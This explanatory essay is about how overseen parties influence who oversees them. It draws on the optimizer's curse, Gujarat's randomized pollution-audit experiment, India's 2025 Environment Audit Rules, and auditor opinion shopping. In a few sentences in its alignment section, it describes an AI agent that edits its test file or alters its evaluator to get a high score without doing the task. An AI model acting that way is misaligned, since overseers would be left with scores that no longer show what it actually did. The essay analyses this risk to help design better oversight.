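# How overseen agents influence who oversees them, and which rules prevent it

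## What it means to influence who oversees you

Oversight means that one party checks another's conduct. Accountants check companies' books, inspectors measure factories' chimney emissions, scholars referee one another's papers, boards watch chief executives, and test programs score the work of AI systems. These checks let outsiders rely on claims they cannot verify. An investor, for example, reads the auditor's opinion instead of recounting the inventory. Relying on that opinion is reasonable to the extent that it depends on the inventory, but less reasonable if the company helped choose the auditor.

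The overseen party is the person, organisation or AI system whose conduct is being checked. The overseer is whoever or whatever does the checking, such as an auditor, a reviewer, a board, an inspector, a test program or a judging model. The overseen party has selection influence when its actions change who its overseer will be, or the terms and settings under which that overseer works. Motive doesn't matter, so a company that picks its own auditor has selection influence even if it picks in good faith.

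The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal bodies for Congress and publishes auditing standards. The *Independence* chapter of those standards distinguishes the party that requests an audit from the party responsible for what the auditors examine, and it requires auditors to be independent of the responsible party. The two parties are separate when a legislature orders an audit of an agency, but they are the same when a company hires its own auditor, which is the clearest case of selection influence. Selection influence can also arise between separate parties if the responsible party can pressure the one that appoints the auditor.

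Bribery, persuasion and flattery differ from influencing who oversees you because they act on the judgement of an overseer who is already in place. The test is whether the action would still change the verdict if the overseer's identity, instructions and job security stayed the same. A bribe would, and so would an honest argument backed by receipts. Nominating a lenient inspector would not, because it works by changing which inspector gets the job.

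Influence on the verdict needs to be distinguished from influence on who gives it, because the overseen party should have some influence on the verdict. A plant that installs a filter should get a better report, but oversight rarely needs the plant's conduct to affect who inspects it. There are exceptions. The overseen party may know of a conflict of interest that the appointing body has missed, and a paper's subject should affect who referees it, since the referee must be competent in that subject.

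### Four channels

Selection influence runs through four main channels:

- Nominating the overseer: an author submits a paper along with the names of three people who would make suitable reviewers.
- Paying or renewing it: a factory pays its inspector and decides each winter whether to sign for another year.
- Changing its settings: a software agent edits the test file that will decide whether its code passes.
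- Removing it: a minister under investigation dismisses the investigator.

Auditors have long recognized most of the kinds of influence on this list. GAO's examples of threats to an auditor's independence include outside interference with the auditor's appointment and pay, pressure to narrow the scope of the work, and the threat of replacement over a disagreement about findings. GAO lists gifts under a separate heading, with family ties and long acquaintance.

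Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, are interested in selection influence mainly because of the third channel. An AI agent, a program that acts by running commands or editing files, may be able to reach its evaluator, which is the code, tests or judging model that scores its work. It can then get a high score either by doing the task or by altering the evaluator, and the score alone doesn't show which it did. Researchers have since formally defined selection influence for agents that learn from feedback.

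### Choosing among honest overseers

Suppose every available overseer honestly reports what it finds and errs in the client's favour as often as against it. If the client collects several reports and submits only the most favourable, that report will predictably be too favourable, even though nobody has lied.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, analysed this effect for decision makers who estimate the value of several options and choose the one that looks best. Even if each estimate is right on average, the chosen option's estimate is too high on average, because an option is more likely to be chosen when its value is overestimated. If each of n independent reports has probability F of falling below some value, the probability that they all do is Fⁿ. This probability shrinks as n grows, so the best report tends to move towards the favourable end of the range.

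The size of the drift depends on the errors. If they are independent and follow the same normal distribution, the best of two reports errs in the client's favour by an average of 0.56 standard deviations, the best of three by 0.85 and the best of five by 1.16. Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) reproduces the table of these figures from the paper. Suppose a plant emits 105 units against a legal limit of 100, and inspectors' readings have a standard deviation of 10. A single inspector reports 105 on average. The lower of two readings averages 99.4, which is inside the limit, and the lowest of five averages 93.4.

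This effect is worse in oversight than in ordinary decisions, where the options differ in quality and those differences reduce the error. Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to that paper gives the average overestimate for three options: 0.85 standard deviations if all three are equally good, 0.54 if one standard deviation separates each from the next, and 0.07 if the gap is three. Inspectors measuring the same plant are all estimating the same quantity, so the client is choosing between them on error alone, or on leniency, which is worse.

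An agent gains less from choosing its overseer when the possible overseers share errors. Suppose a plant can pick the better of two inspectors' readings, and each inspector is equally likely to read too high or too low by a fixed amount. The plant has a 75% chance of at least one flattering reading if the errors are independent, but only a 50% chance if both inspectors use the same faulty instrument, in which case having a choice gains it nothing. A varied pool of overseers is normally an asset because independent errors cancel in an average, but those errors also give a client a wider range of readings to choose from.

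The curse is fairly mild for the decision maker. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a later essay with the same title, points out that the choice may still be good even if the estimate of what it will yield is too optimistic. But an overseer gets only the estimate. A regulator who reads the best of a plant's five reports gets no benefit from the plant's skill in choosing it, and can't easily discount the figure without knowing how many reports the plant commissioned.

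Many overseers give a verdict of pass or fail instead of a number, which makes the effect even easier to compute. Suppose each honest auditor wrongly passes a failing plant 10% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that five auditors all fail it is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59%. A failing plant that may try up to five auditors therefore gets a pass about 41% of the time.

| Overseers the client may try | Average error of the best report, in standard deviations | Chance that a failing plant gets a pass |
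|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 19% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 27% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 41% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 65% |

Letting plants try several auditors also hurts the compliant plants, because their certificates lose value. Suppose half of all plants comply, and an auditor passes 90% of compliant plants and 10% of noncompliant ones. If each plant gets one auditor, 90% of the plants that pass are compliant. If each can try up to five, nearly every compliant plant passes, but so do 41% of the noncompliant ones, and the compliant share of passing plants falls to 71%. With unlimited tries it falls to 50%, which a reader already knew before any audit.

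*Expert Mining and Required Disclosure* (Gelbach 2014) applies the same formula to lawsuits, where a party can hire several sincere experts and put only the helpful one on the stand. If a soil test misses contamination 25% of the time, a polluter who hires five experts has a 76% chance of at least one clean result, and one who hires sixteen has a 99% chance. If the test finds contamination in clean soil only 5% of the time, the opposing side has just a 23% chance of getting a false alarm from five experts. Shopping for overseers is therefore cheapest for the party their mistakes already favour. In Gelbach's model, when the stakes are high enough, each side keeps hiring until it finds a helpful expert, and the court learns nothing from the testimony.

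*The Problem of Biased Experts, and Blinding as a Solution* (Robertson, 2014), a reply to Gelbach, raises the good objection that clients seldom choose experts blindly. It argues that expert witnesses have track records and each additional one costs money, so a competent lawyer picks a favourable expert at the first attempt. The client still gets a favourable expert this way, and the problem is if anything harder to see, because a client who knows the field needs only one overseer and leaves no discarded reports. The client must either see verdicts before choosing among them or be able to predict them, so picking once without knowing how the candidates differ gives no advantage.

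### Wanting to be rehired

The second mechanism requires only that the overseer wants the work again next year and that the client decides whether to offer it, even if no one chooses among reports.

Suppose an inspector earns 10,000 a year from a plant and expects to keep the contract for five more years. If an honest failing report lowers the chance of renewal by 30 percentage points, it costs the inspector about 15,000 in expected income. The inspector therefore gains by slanting the report whenever the expected penalty is less than 15,000. The inspector can do this without inventing a reading, by visiting at a quiet hour or settling each doubtful point in the plant's favor.

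If every inspector reasons like this, the plant never has cause to replace anyone. A long record without a dismissal therefore doesn't show, by itself, whether the plant's power over the contract has no effect on inspectors or influences them so strongly that the plant never needs to use it.

This mechanism resembles bribery because it influences the judgement of an overseer already in post, but it works through selection. If the client had no say over the next contract, the overseer would lose this particular reason to slant the report, whereas a bribe would work just as well on an overseer with a job for life. Robertson makes a similar distinction for expert witnesses, separating selection bias, which comes from who gets picked, from the biases that come with being on one side's team and payroll.

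The two mechanisms appear separately in a model of the bond market. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models credit rating agencies, which grade the risk that a bond will default and are paid by the bond's issuer. The issuer sees a proposed rating and then decides whether to buy it. The agency weighs the fee against the harm to its reputation if a bond it rated highly defaults. It inflates ratings more readily when many investors take them at face value and when the issuer is an important customer. The issuer can also approach two agencies and publish only the better rating. Two competing agencies can therefore serve investors worse than a monopoly would, even though two ratings could in principle provide more information than one.

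Bolton and colleagues then changed the payment rule in their model. If the issuer must pay before it sees the rating, whatever the rating turns out to be, the agency has no reason to inflate it. The issuer can still shop for a favorable rating unless every rating it solicits is automatically disclosed. Outside the model, an agency paid in advance may still have a reason to inflate, because it hopes to rate the client's next bond. An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat changed both how auditors were selected and how they were paid. Testing such changes together can show that the combination works, but not which mechanism had caused the harm.

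### Why honest replacements do not help

Replacing a dishonest auditor, the natural response to a bad audit, does nothing about the first mechanism, because the calculation was already for honest overseers. Better instruments and training do help, even when every auditor is honest, because they make audits more accurate. If auditors wrongly pass a failing plant 2% of the time instead of 10%, five tries yield a pass about 10% of the time instead of 41%.

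With the second mechanism, the replacement inherits the contract along with the job, and some newcomers will yield to the client as their predecessors did. The client's power of renewal also works against a regulator who tries to recruit auditors who would never yield. Suppose half of all auditors are strict and half are lenient, and that all are honest, with the lenient ones sincerely reading ambiguous rules in the plant's favour. Plants always renew a lenient auditor, but they drop a strict one half the time and hire a replacement at random from the same pool. Since half of the replacements are also strict, each round of renewals reduces the number of strict auditors by a quarter. Their share falls from 50% to 37.5% after one round, and to about 12% after five. A regulator who investigated every auditor for dishonesty would find nothing, because none of them has lied or slanted a report.

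## Pollution auditors hired by the plants they inspect

The western Indian state of Gujarat has about 5% of India's people, 19% of its registered manufacturing output and three of its five most polluted rivers. *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, a brief from 3ie, which funds policy evaluations, traces the state's audit system to a 1995 case in which farmers sued the state government for letting industrial waste flow into an irrigation canal. In 1996 the Gujarat High Court ordered highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

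Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested what happens when plants can no longer choose their auditors. They ran a two-year field experiment with the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator, and had independent engineers measure the same chimneys and drains that the auditors had reported on. Studies of oversight can rarely check the overseer's report this way, because it is usually the only measurement.

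### The market before the experiment

The court's scheme was strict on paper. An audit team needed four members with degrees in relevant sciences, and the regulator had to recertify it every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The regulator could decertify a firm that filed inaccurate reports and void its reports on other plants.

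A proper audit required three visits a year, with samples of wastewater and chimney gas sent to a certified laboratory. This cost about 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study. Auditors and plants told Duflo and colleagues that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, roughly $200 to $300, and the plants that disclosed a payment had paid 24,000 rupees on average. Auditors who charged so little probably didn't take all the required measurements.

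The low price also suggests that the plants wanted only a report showing compliance, since a plant that wanted to know its emissions would have had a reason to pay for laboratory work. Auditors who skipped that work could charge less, so competition pushed careful auditors out. The three-year limit did little to prevent this, because the plant also chose the next auditor and a reputation for leniency could win an audit firm business from other plants.

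The regulator barely reviewed the reports because it thought them inaccurate. Industry groups then unsuccessfully asked a court to scrap the audit requirement, arguing that the regulator wasn't following up on the reports.

### Four changes at once

The experiment covered all 473 plants that had to hire private auditors in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers put 233 of them, chosen at random, under new terms and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new terms had four parts:

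- Random assignment: the researchers drew each plant's auditor by lottery, and the plant had to accept the result.
- Pooled payment: the auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, whatever the report contained.
- Backchecks: staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
- Accuracy pay: in the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks.

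To set the accuracy pay, the researchers took the difference between each audit reading and its backcheck, scaled it by how much that pollutant normally varied, and averaged the results. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the bottom quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000. The formula penalised consistent bias more than carelessness, because readings that were too high could offset readings that were too low.

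The lottery took away the plant's power to choose or reappoint its auditor, and the central fund took away its power over the fee. Backchecks and accuracy pay make a false report riskier for any auditor, however it got the job, so they also discourage bribery, which a lottery can't prevent on its own.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges made the same unannounced visits to a sample of the 240 control plants. The auditors of these plants had no warning of the visits, and the results did not affect their pay or the regulator's decisions. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured pollution at 408 plants across both groups.

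### Readings just under the limit

The clearest case is particulate matter, the soot and dust in boiler smoke, which was legally limited to 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors at control plants reported 7% of plants above the limit, while the backchecks found 59% above it. The auditors also reported 73% of readings between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% in the backchecks.

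The backchecks were spread widely on both sides of the limit, while the auditors' readings bunched just inside it. Bunching alone doesn't prove that anyone lied, because plants might spend just enough on filters to pass, or a regulator under industry's influence might have set the limit where most plants already were. But in either case the backchecks would have bunched too. The backchecks also included more very clean plants than the auditors had reported, and an auditor trying to please a client has no reason to make a clean plant look dirtier. Duflo and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, that writing down a figure just inside the limit was cheaper than taking a sample.

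The pattern held for the other pollutants. The table shows the share of readings within the legal limit, calculated from the paper's regression estimates for the end of the second year.

| | Control plants | Plants under the new terms |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' reports | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Backchecks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Difference, in percentage points | 28.8 | 5.4 |

If the backchecks are right, auditors wrongly reported about 29% of all readings at control plants as compliant. That means roughly a third of the passes were false, so a pass was weak evidence of compliance. Under the new terms, the gap between audits and backchecks shrank by about 80%, and only about one pass in twelve was false.

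The new terms didn't end false reporting. In the treatment group, 39% of auditors' particulate readings still fell in the narrow band under the limit, compared with 14% of backcheck readings. Assigning auditors at random also doesn't stop plants from avoiding audits. Around 30% of plants in each group filed no audit, some because they had closed or disputed that the rule applied to them. Duflo and colleagues' results held up when they adjusted for the kinds of plants that didn't file, but they saw signs that especially dirty plants in the control group were not filing.

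### The same auditor on two sets of terms

The new terms might have worked by attracting better auditors. The fee was higher than the market price, more audit firms volunteered than the researchers needed, and the more conscientious firms might have been more eager to join. In that case, the experiment would not have shown that the new terms lead any given auditor to write better reports.

Nine firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked in both groups, using their spare teams to sell audits to control plants in the usual way. Duflo and colleagues could therefore compare each firm with itself. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a treatment plant than at a control plant, slightly more than the 15-point difference across all firms. This difference would have disappeared if the new terms had only changed which firms did the audits.

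These firms also reported pollution levels that were 0.13 standard deviations higher at treatment plants. For the oxygen-consuming waste in a plant's water, that difference is about 27 milligrams per litre, and the limit was 30. A firm might have sent its more careful staff to the treatment plants, but that too would have been a response to the terms.

The evidence is weaker in the most direct test of accuracy, which subtracts the backcheck from each audit reading. Across all firms, the new terms removed nearly 70% of the average understatement. Within firms, the estimate is about a quarter smaller and not statistically significant (p = 0.12), partly because this test uses about 1,100 paired readings instead of 13,000 audit readings. Even so, dirtier plants are unlikely to explain the higher reports, since the backchecks found treatment plants slightly cleaner than control plants, if anything.

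In Gujarat, audit firms that understated pollution for one client reported more of it for another in the same season, so replacing the auditors would probably have done little.

### Which of the four changes mattered

The experiment can't separate the effects of the four changes, because every treatment plant got all of them. Testing each change alone and in every combination would have required 16 groups of about 30 plants each, too few to detect any but very large effects. Duflo and colleagues doubted that some of the changes would work alone. An auditor would still profit from a reputation for leniency if backchecks were added without the lottery. If auditors were assigned by lottery but without a set fee, the price might not cover the cost of measuring. And if nobody checked the work, an auditor could easily pocket a higher fee or share it with the plant.

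At the start of the first year, before accuracy pay was introduced, auditors at treatment plants were already reporting about 0.22 standard deviations more pollution than those at control plants, so some of the effect came from the other three changes. When accuracy pay began, reported pollution at treatment plants rose by a further 0.26 standard deviations relative to control plants.

That jump is suggestive, but the researchers didn't randomise when accuracy pay began, and other things changed at the same time, including the number of firms auditing treatment plants, which grew from 18 to 27. Reported pollution had also been falling during the first year, mainly because plants were cleaning up, according to the researchers. Auditors may also have been slipping back into old habits after seeing that a bad backcheck carried no penalty, in which case the bonus would have repaired a scheme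 that was already weakening.

Backchecks may work even when the plant still chooses its auditor. After the colleges began visiting control plants, audit firms that had recently had a control plant backchecked reported more accurately at other control plants. Duflo and colleagues treat this result as tentative. If it is right, part of the improvement came from auditors' fear of being caught, regardless of who hired them.

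Higher pay alone is the least likely explanation for the better audits. A firm with more money could have done better work for all its clients, but the same firms did better only at plants in the treatment group. Honest work was also not especially profitable, because taking the samples cost about 26,000 rupees more than skipping them, while the new fee was only 21,000 rupees above the old average price.

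The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the old arrangement produced false reports and that the four changes together largely fixed the problem. It is weaker evidence about the effect of letting plants choose their auditors, because two of the changes would have given auditors a reason to be accurate however they were hired.

### Whether the plants polluted less

Pollution at treatment plants ended up 0.21 standard deviations lower than at control plants. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the economists' research network, reports a 28% reduction. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The average depends on a few very dirty control plants. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons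 to think the extreme readings were real.

The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution, and many of their readings stayed above the limit. This fits the way the regulator punished violations, since a plant slightly over the limit risked little even if its auditor reported honestly. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in fewer than 10% of its responses to readings less than one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% of its responses to readings over ten times the limit.

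Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced about $7,300 in benefits. They call these numbers "far from definitive" because the calculation relies on uncertain estimates of the harm from pollution and leaves out some of what plants spent on reducing it.

### Gujarat's reform of 2015

The regulator's leadership approved a version of the new system in 2012. Because the audits were based on a court order, the change also needed the High Court's approval, which came in 2015. Software now assigns auditors to plants at random across the state, and plants pay a fixed fee. J-PAL notes that the software gives neither regulators nor auditors any discretion over who audits which plant. This helps because a plant that can't choose its auditor might otherwise pressure the official who does.

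The regulator didn't adopt the whole package. The 2012 plan included on-site rechecks by academic auditors, but 3ie found in 2019 that officials were still reviewing the audit reports themselves instead. The officials gave no reason, but 3ie suggests that a shortage of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors, might explain it. Neither 3ie nor J-PAL describes an accuracy bonus in the statewide scheme.

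Gujarat thus kept the lottery and the fixed fee, which stop a plant from choosing its auditor and bargaining over the price, but left out the check that catches an auditor who invents readings. Under these rules an auditor has less reason to please the plant than before 2009. It can still save money by not taking samples, however, and a plant can still offer a bribe. The experiment can't show whether the original effect came mostly from the lottery and the fixed fee. If it did, the reform should have kept most of that effect.

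There is little evidence on whether the improvement lasted. 3ie and J-PAL record what the regulator adopted, but neither measures how accurate audits were after 2015. Both also had a stake in the reform's success, because 3ie funded the evaluation and J-PAL researchers carried it out. Duflo and colleagues had warned that the effect might weaken after the two years they studied, for example if backcheckers began colluding with auditors. Without rechecks, the regulator lacks the paired readings that exposed the old system.

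The regulators in the states of Odisha and Andhra Pradesh consulted widely on versions of Gujarat's scheme, but neither had adopted one by 2019. Plants there certified their own compliance in a yearly statement.

### India's Environment Audit Rules

Ten years after Gujarat's reform, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national Environment Audit Rules on 29 August 2025. The rules create a national register of environment auditors, who may be individuals or firms, and an agency to examine, register, monitor and discipline them. The audits supplement government inspections. If an auditor's report conflicts with an official's, the official's prevails, but only with written reasons and a senior officer's approval.

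Rule 13 bears most directly on whether projects can influence who audits them. It requires auditors to be assigned to projects "by a random assignment method". The only qualification is rule 12, which disqualifies auditors who have family, business or financial ties to the project, or who would be checking their own earlier work.

Rule 3(x) is hard to reconcile with assigning auditors by lottery. Under this rule, an auditor's duties include audits undertaken "upon assignment by the project proponent", meaning the company that runs the plant or project. Rule 12(2) also refers to tasks that either the proponent or the government may assign. The rules do not explain how a company can assign an auditor if a lottery must do so.

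One way to reconcile them is to suppose that the company requests the audit and the lottery picks the auditor. The wording of rule 13 supports this, since it makes no exception for audits that companies request. Alternatively, the lottery might cover only audits that the government orders, leaving companies free to hire registered auditors for the rest. Rule 4 lends this some support, because it gives auditors a right to enter premises and take samples only when a government body has assigned the work, which suggests that the drafters had two kinds of audit in mind. If regulators accepted privately arranged audits as proof of compliance, much of Gujarat's old system of plants hiring their own auditors could return, though the auditors would be certified.

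Even on the stricter reading, much depends on who runs the lottery, how long an assignment lasts and whether a company may reject the result, none of which the rules specify. A company could also use the conflict-of-interest rule to influence the draw, because giving an unwanted auditor some other contract makes that auditor ineligible. In a region with few registered auditors, it might need to do this only a few times.

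Rule 14 leaves the amount of the audit fee and the payment procedure to government guidelines. The guidelines could set up a central fund like the one in the experiment, or let each company pay its auditor directly. Direct payment would give a company less influence than it did in the old market, because it could no longer offer the auditor another contract. But the company could still pay late, or dispute the bill after a bad report. The amount of the fee matters too, because a randomly assigned auditor has as much reason as any other to skip measurements the fee doesn't cover.

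The rules also don't require anyone to backcheck auditors by repeating a random share of their readings. The agency must monitor auditors' performance, and the government may bar those who falsify data. But Gujarat's old scheme also threatened dishonest auditors with decertification, and the threat had little effect without regular rechecks.

The scheme was still in preparation in mid-2026. The ministry appointed the National Productivity Council, a government body under the commerce ministry, to run it for five years from 18 March 2026, according to the council's *About Environment Audit Designated Agency*. The council's tasks include setting eligibility criteria, holding examinations and registering auditors, according to The Week's *National Productivity Council to act as designated agency for environment audit* (2026). Draft guidelines then appeared online by accident, and the council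 told readers in its *Corrigendum* to disregard them and wait for a final version approved by the ministry.

On 5 June 2026 the environment minister, Bhupender Yadav, said the process and rules for third-party audits were complete (ANI, *Third-Party Audits Mandated to Curb Illegal Mining*, 2026). That same week, the National Productivity Council's website still marked all its application routes for auditors "Coming Soon". The council hadn't yet begun to register the auditors that a lottery would choose from.

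## Company auditors and the managers they audit

A company listed on a stock exchange must publish audited accounts every year, and it picks and pays its own auditor, as a plant did under Gujarat's old scheme. The auditor gives an opinion on whether the accounts present the company's finances fairly, and usually concludes that they do. Managers of a struggling company have most to fear from a going-concern opinion, a warning that the company may soon fail, because it can lower the share price and make it harder to raise money.

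In a large company, unlike a small plant, the managers who prepare the accounts don't own the business. Shareholders and lenders rely on those accounts, and a board of directors supervises the managers on the shareholders' behalf. The company can therefore choose its own auditor without letting the managers choose who checks their work, provided that the directors make the choice and the managers don't control the directors.

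The US Congress tried to make auditors more independent of managers with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which it passed after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Most large companies already had an audit committee, a small group of directors, but in practice managers had often chosen the auditor. The act made each listed company's audit committee directly responsible for hiring, paying and overseeing the auditor. Committee members must be independent, so they can't take consulting fees from the company. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect and discipline audit firms.

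### Estimating the opinion a company avoided

Opinion shopping is when a company chooses or keeps an auditor because it expects a more favourable opinion. It is hard to detect because researchers can't see the opinion a different auditor would have given. Early US studies compared the old auditor's last opinion with the new auditor's first one, found no general improvement, and concluded that shopping was futile.

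That comparison can miss successful opinion shopping. Suppose 30 of 100 companies received going-concern opinions last year, and business then gets worse. If all 100 kept their auditors, 50 would receive one this year. Instead they all switch, and only 30 do. The comparison shows no change, even though switching spared 20 companies a going-concern opinion.

Lennox (2000), in *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?*, devised a test that estimates the missing opinion, and applied it to British companies. Lennox (2002), in *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees*, repeated it on US data from 1996 to 1998, with 828 auditor dismissals and 18,445 cases in which a company kept its auditor. The test has three steps:

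1. Fit a model that predicts the chance of an unfavourable opinion from last year's opinion and from the company's size, growth, debts, profits and other financial figures. The model includes both companies that switched and companies that stayed, and it lets new auditors weigh each factor differently from incumbents.
2. Use the model to calculate two probabilities for every company: the chance of an unfavourable opinion if it keeps its auditor, and the chance if it switches.
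3. Subtract the second probability from the first, and test whether the difference predicts which companies dismiss their auditors, after allowing for other common reasons to switch.

If a company has a 45% chance of a bad opinion from its present auditor and a 25% chance from a new one, switching would reduce the risk of a bad opinion by 20 percentage points. Lennox found that, in both countries, the larger this reduction, the more likely companies were to dismiss their auditor. This wouldn't happen if companies chose auditors without regard to the opinion.

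In the US data, new auditors were harsher than incumbents on companies that had received a clean opinion the year before, but more lenient on companies that had received an unfavourable one. Companies therefore had a reason to switch auditors after an unfavourable opinion and to keep the same auditor after a clean one.

Lennox classed 142 of the 828 dismissals, or 17%, as opinion shopping. Switching lowered these companies' predicted chance of an unfavourable opinion by an average of 18 percentage points, but raised it by 1.7 points for the other 686. The average reduction across all 828 was less than two points, which helps explain why the earlier comparisons found nothing.

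The 17% figure is less certain than the overall pattern. It counts every dismissal that improved the company's predicted odds, so it would include a company that changed auditors to save on fees and happened to get a more lenient one. The timing of the dismissals is better evidence of motive. The median shopping dismissal came 28 days before the end of the financial year, compared with 85 days for other dismissals. Lennox suggests that shoppers may wait until they can tell what the current auditor will conclude, want to give the new one less time to find problems, or need longer to find a compliant firm.

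The method also assumes that companies with similar published figures would have received similar audit opinions. But managers and auditors know things the figures don't show, such as whether a bank is about to renew a loan. If companies that switch auditors differ in these ways from companies that stay, the estimate of the missing opinion will be wrong.

### Committees that objected before 2002

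US companies already had to disclose whether their audit committee had approved a change of auditor, so Lennox could check whether committees resisted opinion shopping. Among the 684 auditor dismissals at companies with an audit committee, the committee approved 38% of those classed as opinion shopping and 65% of the rest.

A missing approval could mean that the committee objected or that nobody had consulted it. Lennox used the number of committee meetings to tell these apart. Committees that took part in a dismissal tended to meet more often that year, and committees met about as often for shopping dismissals as for others. The lower approval rate for shopping dismissals therefore probably reflects objections.

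Every committee in this sample that disapproved of a dismissal had failed to stop it. Companies didn't report the committee's view when they kept an auditor, so Lennox couldn't count the dismissals that committees had blocked. The data show that committees often recognised opinion shopping, but not how often they prevented it.

Independent committee members were also more likely to leave in years when, by Lennox's estimates, the committee had probably objected to opinion shopping. There was no clear pattern for members with ties to the company or for directors outside the committee. The independent members may have resigned in protest, or managers may have pushed them out, in which case managers were influencing who chooses the auditor as well as who the auditor is. The strength of a rule that gives this choice to a committee therefore depends on the rules about who can appoint and remove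 its members.

### Distressed companies after the reform

Choi, Chung, Sonu and Zang used a similar approach to study about 3,560 distressed US companies over nine years spanning the reform. The American Accounting Association's *Opinion-shopping for auditors pays off for troubled firms* (2019) summarises their results. They classed 57% of the companies as opinion shoppers. Of these, 16% received going-concern opinions, compared with 28% of the others. Among 142 companies that filed for bankruptcy, 45% of the shoppers had received clean opinions beforehand, compared with 19% of the others.

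Choi and colleagues counted a company as a shopper if it took the course that their model associated with better opinions, and for many companies that meant keeping their auditor. The 57% could include companies that never thought about switching, so it doesn't mean that most of these companies looked for a new auditor. The gap between 16% and 28% also comes partly from the method, which sorts companies by whether they took the course more likely to avoid a going-concern opinion.

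Choi and colleagues' result on misstatements doesn't have this problem, because they didn't use misstatements to classify the companies. Shoppers that switched auditors were more likely to have misstated their accounts, while those that kept their auditor were no more likely to have done so than non-shoppers. Choi and colleagues suggest that a new auditor is easier to pressure because it has spent money learning about the client and needs to keep the contract long enough to recover it. The audit firms that took on the most switching shoppers also did worse work for their other clients.

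The reform seems to have had only a temporary effect. Shopping fell sharply from 2004 to 2006 and then returned to its level before the PCAOB existed. Every listed company came under the new rules at about the same time, so the fall could reflect caution after the scandals as much as the rules. Shopping returned even though audit committees still had the legal power to hire the auditor, which suggests that giving them this power had not solved the problem.

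### Switching to a better-informed auditor

A company can also change who audits it without changing audit firms, by moving to another partner or office of the same firm. In a 2016 study of China, Feng Chen, Songlan Peng and colleagues found that clients successfully shopped for favorable opinions among individual partners. Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues (2022), in *Opinion-shopping*, applied Lennox's method to many years of Spanish data and found shopping between firms but not between partners. A rule that covers only changes of firm could therefore miss some of the shopping in China but little of it in Spain.

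Chen, Francis and Hou (2017), in *Opinion Shopping through Same-Firm Audit Office Switches*, studied US companies that moved between offices of one audit firm from 2000 to 2017. These companies avoided going-concern opinions by moving, as opinion shoppers would. But successful moves were more common among companies at low risk of bankruptcy, and they led to offices that seldom gave going-concern opinions to companies that then survived. Companies that moved successfully also reported higher-quality earnings afterwards than companies whose moves didn't succeed. Chen and colleagues conclude that the companies were mostly looking for a better-informed auditor. According to the Smith School of Business' *Shopping for a Pretty Picture or An Accurate One?*, they tended to move to larger offices with relevant expertise.

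A low rate of false alarms can't establish this on its own, because an office that never issued a going-concern opinion would raise no false alarms. The low bankruptcy risk and the better earnings reports are stronger evidence. If a healthy company leaves an office that wrongly doubts its survival, the new auditor's opinion is more favourable and more accurate.

This is a drawback of taking the choice away from companies, since a client may know that an auditor doesn't understand its industry. But the finding doesn't readily apply to changes of firm. When a company switches offices within a firm, that firm's reputation and money are still at risk if the audit fails, and Choi and colleagues found more misstatements among opinion shoppers that changed auditors. Lennox's test identifies companies that take the more favourable course, but only evidence on later events can show whether the more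 favourable opinion was right.

### Who chooses the auditor in practice

Several studies have examined whether managers still influence the choice of auditor, which the 2002 act gave to audit committees. Dhaliwal and colleagues (2015) examined 420 appointments of Big Four auditors (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) after the reform. They found that companies were more likely to hire an audit firm where one of their senior officers had once worked, but found no consistent fall in audit quality when companies did so.

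Chief executives and chief financial officers often sit on other companies' boards, where they get to know those companies' auditors. In *The Impact of CEO/CFO Outside Directorships on Auditor Selection and Audit Quality*, Yu, Kwak and colleagues (2018) studied 754 companies that switched to a Big Four auditor between 2003 and 2013, to see whether they chose a firm their executives knew through a board seat they still held. Among companies with a tie to PwC, 36% chose PwC, compared with 21% of those without one. Across all four firms, the figures were 49% and 29%.

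Yu and colleagues tested whether companies hire connected auditors because a familiar auditor is a safer choice. They found that companies were no more likely to hire a connected auditor that had served the other company well. Companies with stronger governance, such as a more independent board, were less likely to hire a connected auditor, which fits the view that executives wanted these auditors more than directors did.

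Yu and colleagues then compared audit quality before and after the switch. Compared with companies that moved to an unconnected auditor, those that moved to a connected one became more likely to misstate their accounts, made larger accounting adjustments that depended on managers' judgement, and more often matched or narrowly beat the previous year's earnings. They suggest that the executive has more bargaining power over a connected auditor because the executive has some influence over two of its contracts instead of one.

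The evidence for this fall in quality is only suggestive. Only 73 companies moved from an unconnected auditor to a connected one, and missing data reduced the sample further. When Yu and colleagues compared these companies with similar ones that had hired unconnected auditors, only two of four quality measures showed a decline, and both results were weak. The decline was clearer when the same local office audited both companies, where an executive would have the most influence. A 2016 study by Lennox and Yu instead found higher audit quality after companies hired auditors known to their directors or executives. That study grouped executives with outside directors, who have less reason to want a lenient audit.

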